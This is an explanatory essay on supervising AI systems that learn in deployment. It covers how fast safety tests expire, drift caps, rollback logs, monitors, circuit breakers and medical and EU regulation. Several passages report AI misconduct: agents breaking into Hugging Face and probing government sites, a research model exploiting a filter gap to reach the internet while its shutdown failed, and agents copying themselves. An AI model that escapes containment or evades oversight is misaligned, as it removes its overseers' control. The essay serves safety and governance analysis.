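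A released model also comes with benchmark reports, security reviews and often an outside body's approval, all of which refer to one exact set of weights. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) presents the loss of this certification, more than the cost of computing, as the main drawback of learning in deployment. It describes weight updates that leave the released file unchanged. The documents would then still refer to the right file, but the model's behaviour could have changed since the tests.

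How quickly a test result expires depends on how often the system changes and how likely each change is to matter. Suppose a test has shown that a safeguard works, such as CodeBot's refusal to write malware. If each update has a chance $p$ of breaking it, independently of the others, and nothing repairs it, the chance that it has broken after $n$ updates is

$$P(n) = 1 - (1-p)^n.$$

With an update every five hours there are $8{,}760 / 5 = 1{,}752$ updates in a year. If $p$ is 0.1%, then

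$$P(1{,}752) = 1 - 0.999^{1{,}752} \approx 0.83.$$

The safeguard has an even chance of breaking within 693 updates, or 144 days. In this example, that is the test result's half-life.

The 0.1% figure is invented, and the answer depends heavily on it. At 0.01% per update, the chance of a break within a year is about 16%. At 1%, a break is practically certain. Nobody has measured this rate for a real product, and a rate of 0.1% would be difficult to measure. A model's answers vary, and the AI models that judge those answers make mistakes, so two tests of an unchanged model can give different results. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) therefore first estimates how much apparent change is only noise.

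The assumption of independence matters just as much. Suppose that in one product out of ten, the work rewards breaking the safeguard and each update has a 1% chance of breaking it, while the other nine carry no risk. The average chance per update is still 0.1% at the start, but after a year only about 10% of the products have lost the safeguard, instead of 83%. The experiments on character training suggest that real risks are similarly uneven, since the models lost the rules that their rewards worked against and kept some of the others.

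Repair makes more difference than anything else. If staff tested the safeguard every week and restored it whenever it had failed, the chance of it being broken at any given moment would be about 1.7%. It would probably still break at some point in the year, but it would rarely stay broken for more than a few days. This requires a test that detects the break and a repair that works fully, and the repairs that Shao and colleagues tried worked only in part. Chan warns that frequent testing can spoil the tests, because a system that learns from everything it does may learn from being tested.

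The formula also treats a safeguard as either working or broken. In the Absolute Zero models, safety declined gradually. If many small changes add up to a failed test, no single update causes the failure, and its timing may be fairly predictable. The customer-service agent, which changed suddenly after one refund, fits the formula better.

Pacchiardi and colleagues raise a harder problem with estimating the risk by letting copies of a system learn in a simulation before release. Two copies that start out almost identical may behave very differently after slightly different experiences, as weather forecasts diverge after small errors in measurement. A system may also tend to settle into one of several patterns of behaviour and rarely leave it. A hundred simulated copies could all settle into harmless patterns, even though an unusual series of real customers would lead the system into a dangerous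 one. Users' approval could then keep it there, as the customer's high rating did for the agent that gave refunds.

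## How a system that keeps learning could be supervised

The simplest way to keep test results current would be to test a system again after every update. Pacchiardi and colleagues call this the ideal but consider it infeasible for systems that learn often and separately for each user. Suppose a million programmers each have their own copy of the coding assistant, and every copy updates its weights overnight. Even if a full set of safety tests took only an hour on one chip, testing every copy daily would require about 42,000 chips running around the clock. Most proposals therefore restrict what a system can learn between tests, or make what it has learned easier to see and undo.

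### Lessons that people can read

If an assistant's weights stay fixed and it keeps only text, everything it has learned is in that text. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* notes that staff or a monitoring model can then check what the assistant kept as well as what it read. This would help against a user who supplies dangerous knowledge in small, harmless-looking pieces, because the assistant would have to write the pieces down to use them later. People can also delete a bad note. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative compares removing a bad lesson from the weights to brain surgery and says nobody knows how to do it reliably.

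But text is also easy to copy. A file of 50,000 tokens takes up about 200 kilobytes, while the 284 billion parameters of DeepSeek v4 Flash would take up 284 gigabytes at one byte each, more than a million times as much. An agent could pass on what it had learned by sending its notes in a message, and any capable model could use them, whereas an adapter works only with the model it was made for. The blogger Egg Syntax has described how agents might reproduce by copying the files that define their personality and starting new agents with them. Deleting the original notes would not remove such copies. Subramani and colleagues still worry more about shared memories that nobody can read, which seems right, because a company can at least search its computers for copied text.

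Readable notes can also mislead inspectors. The notes that a coding agent kept about fixing ordinary programs made it refuse far fewer harmful requests, yet an inspector would probably have approved every line. A model's written reasoning doesn't always reveal its real goals, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) points out, and the same could be true of its notes.

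A company that let a model learn only by keeping notes would give up whatever the model can learn only through its weights. If Byrnes is right, this loss includes the open-ended learning he considers most dangerous, so the restriction would make the system safer but less useful.

### A cap on drift

Regulators could instead let the weights change but require the system to stay within a measurable distance of the version that passed its tests. If it moved further, it would have to stop learning until somebody had tested it again. One way to measure the distance is

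$$D = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\sum_y p_t(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{p_t(y \mid x)}{p_0(y \mid x)}\right],$$

where $p_0$ gives the tested version's probability of each answer $y$ to a request $x$, and $p_t$ gives the current version's. The company would need to keep the tested version running so that it could compare the two on a sample of requests.

An average like this can miss the changes that matter most. Suppose one request in ten is about recording times, and the assistant learns to use UTC 99% of the time instead of 50%. That adds about 0.064 to $D$. Now suppose one request in 10,000 is for malware, and the assistant goes from refusing 99% of these requests to 1%. That adds only about 0.00045. The useful change adds about 140 times as much to $D$ as the loss of the safeguard, so any cap on $D$ that permits the first will permit the second.

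A separate cap for malware requests would solve this, since the distance on those requests alone is 4.5. But people would have to list in advance every kind of request that needed its own cap, and a system that learns new things will receive requests nobody thought of. Caps also restrict useful learning. When Elcock and colleagues penalised models for moving away from their original behaviour, the penalty prevented improvements as well as harm.

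Pacchiardi and colleagues would also limit how much experience a system can accumulate, so that it never learns for longer than people can predict the results. To make predictions easier, they suggest "contractive" update rules, which bring two slightly different copies closer together when both have the same experiences. If $z$ and $z'$ are the copies' internal states and $F$ is the update rule, then

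$$\lVert F(z, x) - F(z', x) \rVert \le c\,\lVert z - z' \rVert, \qquad c < 1.$$

With $c = 0.9$, 50 shared experiences shrink any difference between the copies to about half a percent of its original size, so small errors in measuring the system would not ruin a forecast. But if one copy learned the UTC rule on Monday and the other didn't, that difference would shrink too, which means a strictly contractive learner would be predictable partly because it forgot what it had learned.

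### Logs and reversal

Suppose the assistant picks up a bad habit on Tuesday and nobody notices until Friday. If the company saved the weights every night, it can restore Monday's version, but the assistant loses everything it has learned since. The company can't subtract Tuesday's change alone, because that change also affected the training that followed. With a full log of the training, staff could go back to Monday's version and repeat the week's training without the bad examples.

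A log would also help establish whether harm came from the original training or from something the system learned later. But it would have to contain what users wrote, which might include their companies' secrets. Saving every version is also expensive. Even at 50 megabytes for each adapter, saving an update every five hours would take up about 88 gigabytes a year for one user, or 88 petabytes for a million. A company would probably keep only some of the versions, so it could not always return to the last good one.

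It would be better if the system never learned the bad lesson. It could delay each update until a monitor had approved the output it was based on, and learn nothing from outputs the monitor rejected. Subramani and colleagues don't expect this to reduce the system's ability much. However, the monitor has to detect the mistake. One that relied on customers' ratings, for example, would have let the customer-service agent learn to give unreasonable refunds. A monitor adjusted to the released version of the system may also raise false alarms about things the system has since learned to do properly, and miss new faults.

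Pacchiardi and colleagues propose a circuit breaker that pauses or reverses learning when a system becomes hard to predict. They would first let copies of the system learn in a simulation, testing them at intervals with learning switched off so that they don't learn from the tests. The results would train another model to forecast how a system's behaviour will change, and the breaker would trip if the forecasts became unreliable. This could catch gradual drift early, but real users may be unlike any in the simulation, so the forecasting model would also have to detect when a situation was too unfamiliar to forecast reliably.

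### Fixed parts and tested snapshots

Developers could put safety behaviour in a part of the system that never changes and confine learning to another part. Today's networks don't have this separation, since the weights that make a model refuse a request also help it do its work. Learning could be confined to an adapter, which leaves the original weights unchanged, but the adapter can still override them. For example, if the fixed weights give refusal a log-odds score of 4, the model refuses 98% of the time. An adapter that adds −6 lowers the score to −2, and the model then refuses only 12% of the time. Comparing the fixed weights with the approved file would not reveal this change, because the two would still be identical.

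The fixed part would therefore need to be able to override the rest of the system, as a filter on outputs or a controller of learning might. Dupoux and colleagues' System M would at least give people a fixed controller to restrict. A fixed filter works well for things that don't change, such as abusive language, but the system may learn to do harm in ways the filter was not designed to detect.

An AI company could also keep the learning system to itself and sell frozen snapshots of it. Staff would test each snapshot thoroughly before it replaced the previous one in customers' products. This preserves the main advantage of testing before release, and Cursor already does something like this every five hours. However, customers would get new skills late, and a shared snapshot would not reflect the unwritten rules of the programmer's company unless it also kept notes. More seriously, snapshots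 would not protect the AI company from the original system, which would keep learning with access to the AI company's most sensitive computers.

### Checks inside the network

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative compares today's safety tests to a driving test for a car that rebuilds its engine afterwards. Inspectors could instead check after every update that the model's internal safeguards are still in place. For example, if researchers knew which 50 internal features make a model refuse harmful requests, they could check those rather than try thousands of prompts. They might also find a safeguard weakening while the model still passed its tests.

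Checking a network's internal features as it learns would be an excellent solution if it worked, but the methods aren't ready. Researchers usually map the internals of one fixed network, and they have no mature way to follow a feature through a million updates. A check could miss a change if a feature survived but the rest of the network stopped using it. It could also raise a false alarm if the network lost its original refusal feature but developed another way to refuse. The checks would have to be automatic and use little compute, so people would depend on other software to inspect the network.

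Some monitoring of this kind already exists. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that read a model's internal activity at every token it produces. They pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which use more computing power to examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI estimates that the whole system needs about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. The detectors look for signs of bad conduct but can't confirm that a safeguard still works after an update.

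### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI introduced this monitoring after its agents broke into Hugging Face. In August 2026 it said it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold while staff used smaller runs to study the models' behaviour. These models were learning in training from tasks set by the company, not from their own work in deployment. But the pauses show how quickly people can stop a powerful model that is still learning.

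Under the August rules, OpenAI aimed to alert staff within 30 minutes after its monitors detected something concerning. If the alert involved a critical security boundary, staff had another 30 minutes to confirm it was false, and were expected to pause the work if they couldn't.

The next failure came on 20 September, when a research model in a restricted environment found a gap in the filter meant to keep it off the internet and used the gap to ask an outside chatbot about a research question. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand.

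OpenAI suspended training, evaluation and the use of tools for its most capable models, and said it would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company also expected to have to "hit pause" again. OpenAI would not resume training the model that had reached the internet, and planned to start a new run with better alignment. Abandoning a model removes everything it has learned, good and bad. OpenAI could do this with a research model, but it would be much harder with a system that thousands of businesses had spent a year teaching.

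OpenAI has since built a central system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. The company's *Control Room* explains that this system should keep working when other systems fail, and that model output stops if it goes down.

The 35 seconds begin only when somebody decides to intervene. If the alert and the decision each took the full 30 minutes allowed in August, a model could run for an hour before that. An hour is less than the time between two of Cursor's updates, but a system that made an adapter every second could update itself 3,600 times in that hour. Halting its output would not undo those updates, so it would need a saved version to return to as well as a fast switch.

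OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* also proposes requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. OpenAI hopes these will eventually become safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk used in aviation and nuclear power, but admits that AI models are hard to analyse so rigorously. A system that learned continuously would have no natural points at which to require a safety case, as a training run does, so a company or regulator would have to create them, for example by stopping all learning once a month.

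### Changes approved in advance

Medical regulators faced the problem of changing software before most AI companies did. In December 2022, Congress allowed the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorise a "predetermined change control plan" along with a medical device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without applying again. In its final guidance for devices that use AI, published in December 2024, the FDA asks for a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The manufacturer should also explain whether updates will happen automatically and whether every device will receive the same updates.

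Suppose a program looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays and learns from radiologists' corrections. Its plan allows it to adapt to new scanners, provided it still detects at least 95% of collapsed lungs in a set of test images that it never trains on. A hospital buys a new scanner, and after a month of corrections the program produces an update. If the updated program detects 96%, the manufacturer can release it without asking the FDA again. If it detects 93%, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan. If it has also learned to report broken ribs, the manufacturer needs a new authorisation, because that change is outside the plan and gives the program a new use.

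The plan works only if its tests catch harmful updates. Suppose children make up 5% of the test cases, and an update lowers detection among them from 95% to 70% but raises it among adults to 97.4%. The overall rate is then about 96%, and the update passes. A plan that required a separate result for children would have stopped it. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite work by Kerstin Vokinger and others that recommends monitoring medical devices after approval and running standard tests while the devices learn. These checks could also reveal problems that the plan did not cover.

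The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has a similar rule for high-risk systems, which include many medical devices. These systems must pass a conformity assessment, a check that they meet the Act's requirements, and another after a "substantial modification". Article 43 exempts changes to systems that continue to learn if the provider determined the changes in advance and included them in the technical documentation for the first assessment. The update for the new scanner would need no new assessment if the manufacturer had documented it this way. Learning to report broken ribs would need one, because it changes the program's intended purpose. An unplanned change counts as substantial only if it affects the system's purpose or its compliance.

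Article 15 of the Act also requires providers to eliminate or reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, and to address any feedback loops that remain. Suppose radiologists see the program's verdict before they form their own, and often accept it when they are unsure. The program then learns from agreement that it caused, and may become more confident in its mistakes. The manufacturer could have some radiologists read the X-rays before seeing the program's verdict, and train the program only on their readings.

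The Act originally scheduled these rules to apply to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying this by up to a year.

Both laws suit a program with one job, because its manufacturer can describe what it should learn and measure whether it has. Developers could write such a plan for an open-ended learner, meant to discover things they don't know, only by limiting which kinds of discovery it could keep. The programmer's assistant would normally fall outside both laws, since it is neither a medical device nor, in ordinary office use, a high-risk system.

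### Rules for general-purpose systems

Laws on general-purpose AI mostly assume a finished model. In *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, the legal scholar Wilf-Townsend (2025) points out that both the AI Act and California's SB 53 decide which models need stricter rules based on the computing power used to train them. That figure becomes a worse guide to a model's abilities if the model keeps learning in use. There could also be at least as many different models as there are users. A regulator might audit a model before release and find that it gives little help with biological weapons, but a university laboratory could then teach it more over a year of use.

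If a model kept learning while in use, it would also be harder to decide who is liable for harm. In Wilf-Townsend's example, a developer makes sure that its model doesn't discriminate by race. Another company adapts the model for insurers, and an insurance agent uses it for months without realising that it is learning from this use to discriminate against clients. The agent causes the change but doesn't intend it and probably couldn't detect it. The developer has the expertise to detect it but no longer controls the model. Rules that focus on developers' conduct rather than on particular models wouldn't solve this problem, because the harmful change happens after the developer's work is done.

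Wilf-Townsend expects pressure to monitor individual copies continuously, or to regulate how developers allow their models to change. Continuous monitoring would threaten users' privacy and be much harder if the copies ran on users' own computers. Regulating the learning mechanism seems more practical, because a developer can build in ways to limit, log or reverse updates before it gives up control of the model. Intentional misuse is a simpler case, since there is a strong argument for holding users responsible if they deliberately teach a model to break the law. Even then, the user may be hard to find or unable to pay for the damage.

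Some US politicians would go much further. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits. Its effect on systems that keep learning would depend heavily on how those traits are defined. A ban on any system that changes itself in use could cover even an assistant that keeps a notes file, but a ban on AI that builds better AI, which Casar has called a priority for the next Congress, would not restrict learning in use.

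### Whether competition would defeat the limits

Each of these safeguards makes a learning system slower, more expensive or less able to adapt, so a company that accepted them might lose customers to one that didn't. Subramani and colleagues expect that once continual learning is widespread, someone will release an open model with no limit on its updates. If it were much more capable than the limited systems, the big companies would be tempted to drop their limits too. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that their recommendations are voluntary, and that concern for sales and reputation will persuade only some developers to follow them.

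The events of 2026 partly support this objection. OpenAI accepted what it called "great cost and delays" to secure its research, but only after its agents had attacked another company. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic argued its own safeguards prevented the misbehaviour that might make such a pause necessary, and that neither company was stopping development. Condon reported that in September President Trump agreed with China's President Xi Jinping to share information about AI dangers, but then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was ahead of China and intended to stay there.

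The pressure would be weaker if limited systems were good enough for most work. HunterJay expects notes to be enough for many office jobs, and businesses have their own reasons to want lessons that staff can read and correct. A bank, for example, would probably pay for an assistant whose mistakes it could trace. Unlimited learning would help most in difficult research, where Subramani and colleagues think some tasks may require it. The risk from a capable and poorly understood system would also be highest there.

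Rules that apply to every company could remove the advantage of dropping the limits on learning. OpenAI now supports industry standards and compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop, even if this slows its own progress. But such rules work only if companies expect to lose more money than they gain by breaking them. If unlimited learning were worth $100 million a year to a company, and inspectors caught one violation in ten, the fine would have to exceed $1 billion. Inspectors would have the most trouble catching a company that sold tested snapshots of a system while letting the original learn without limits on its own computers. They would therefore need access to the company's internal systems as well as its products.
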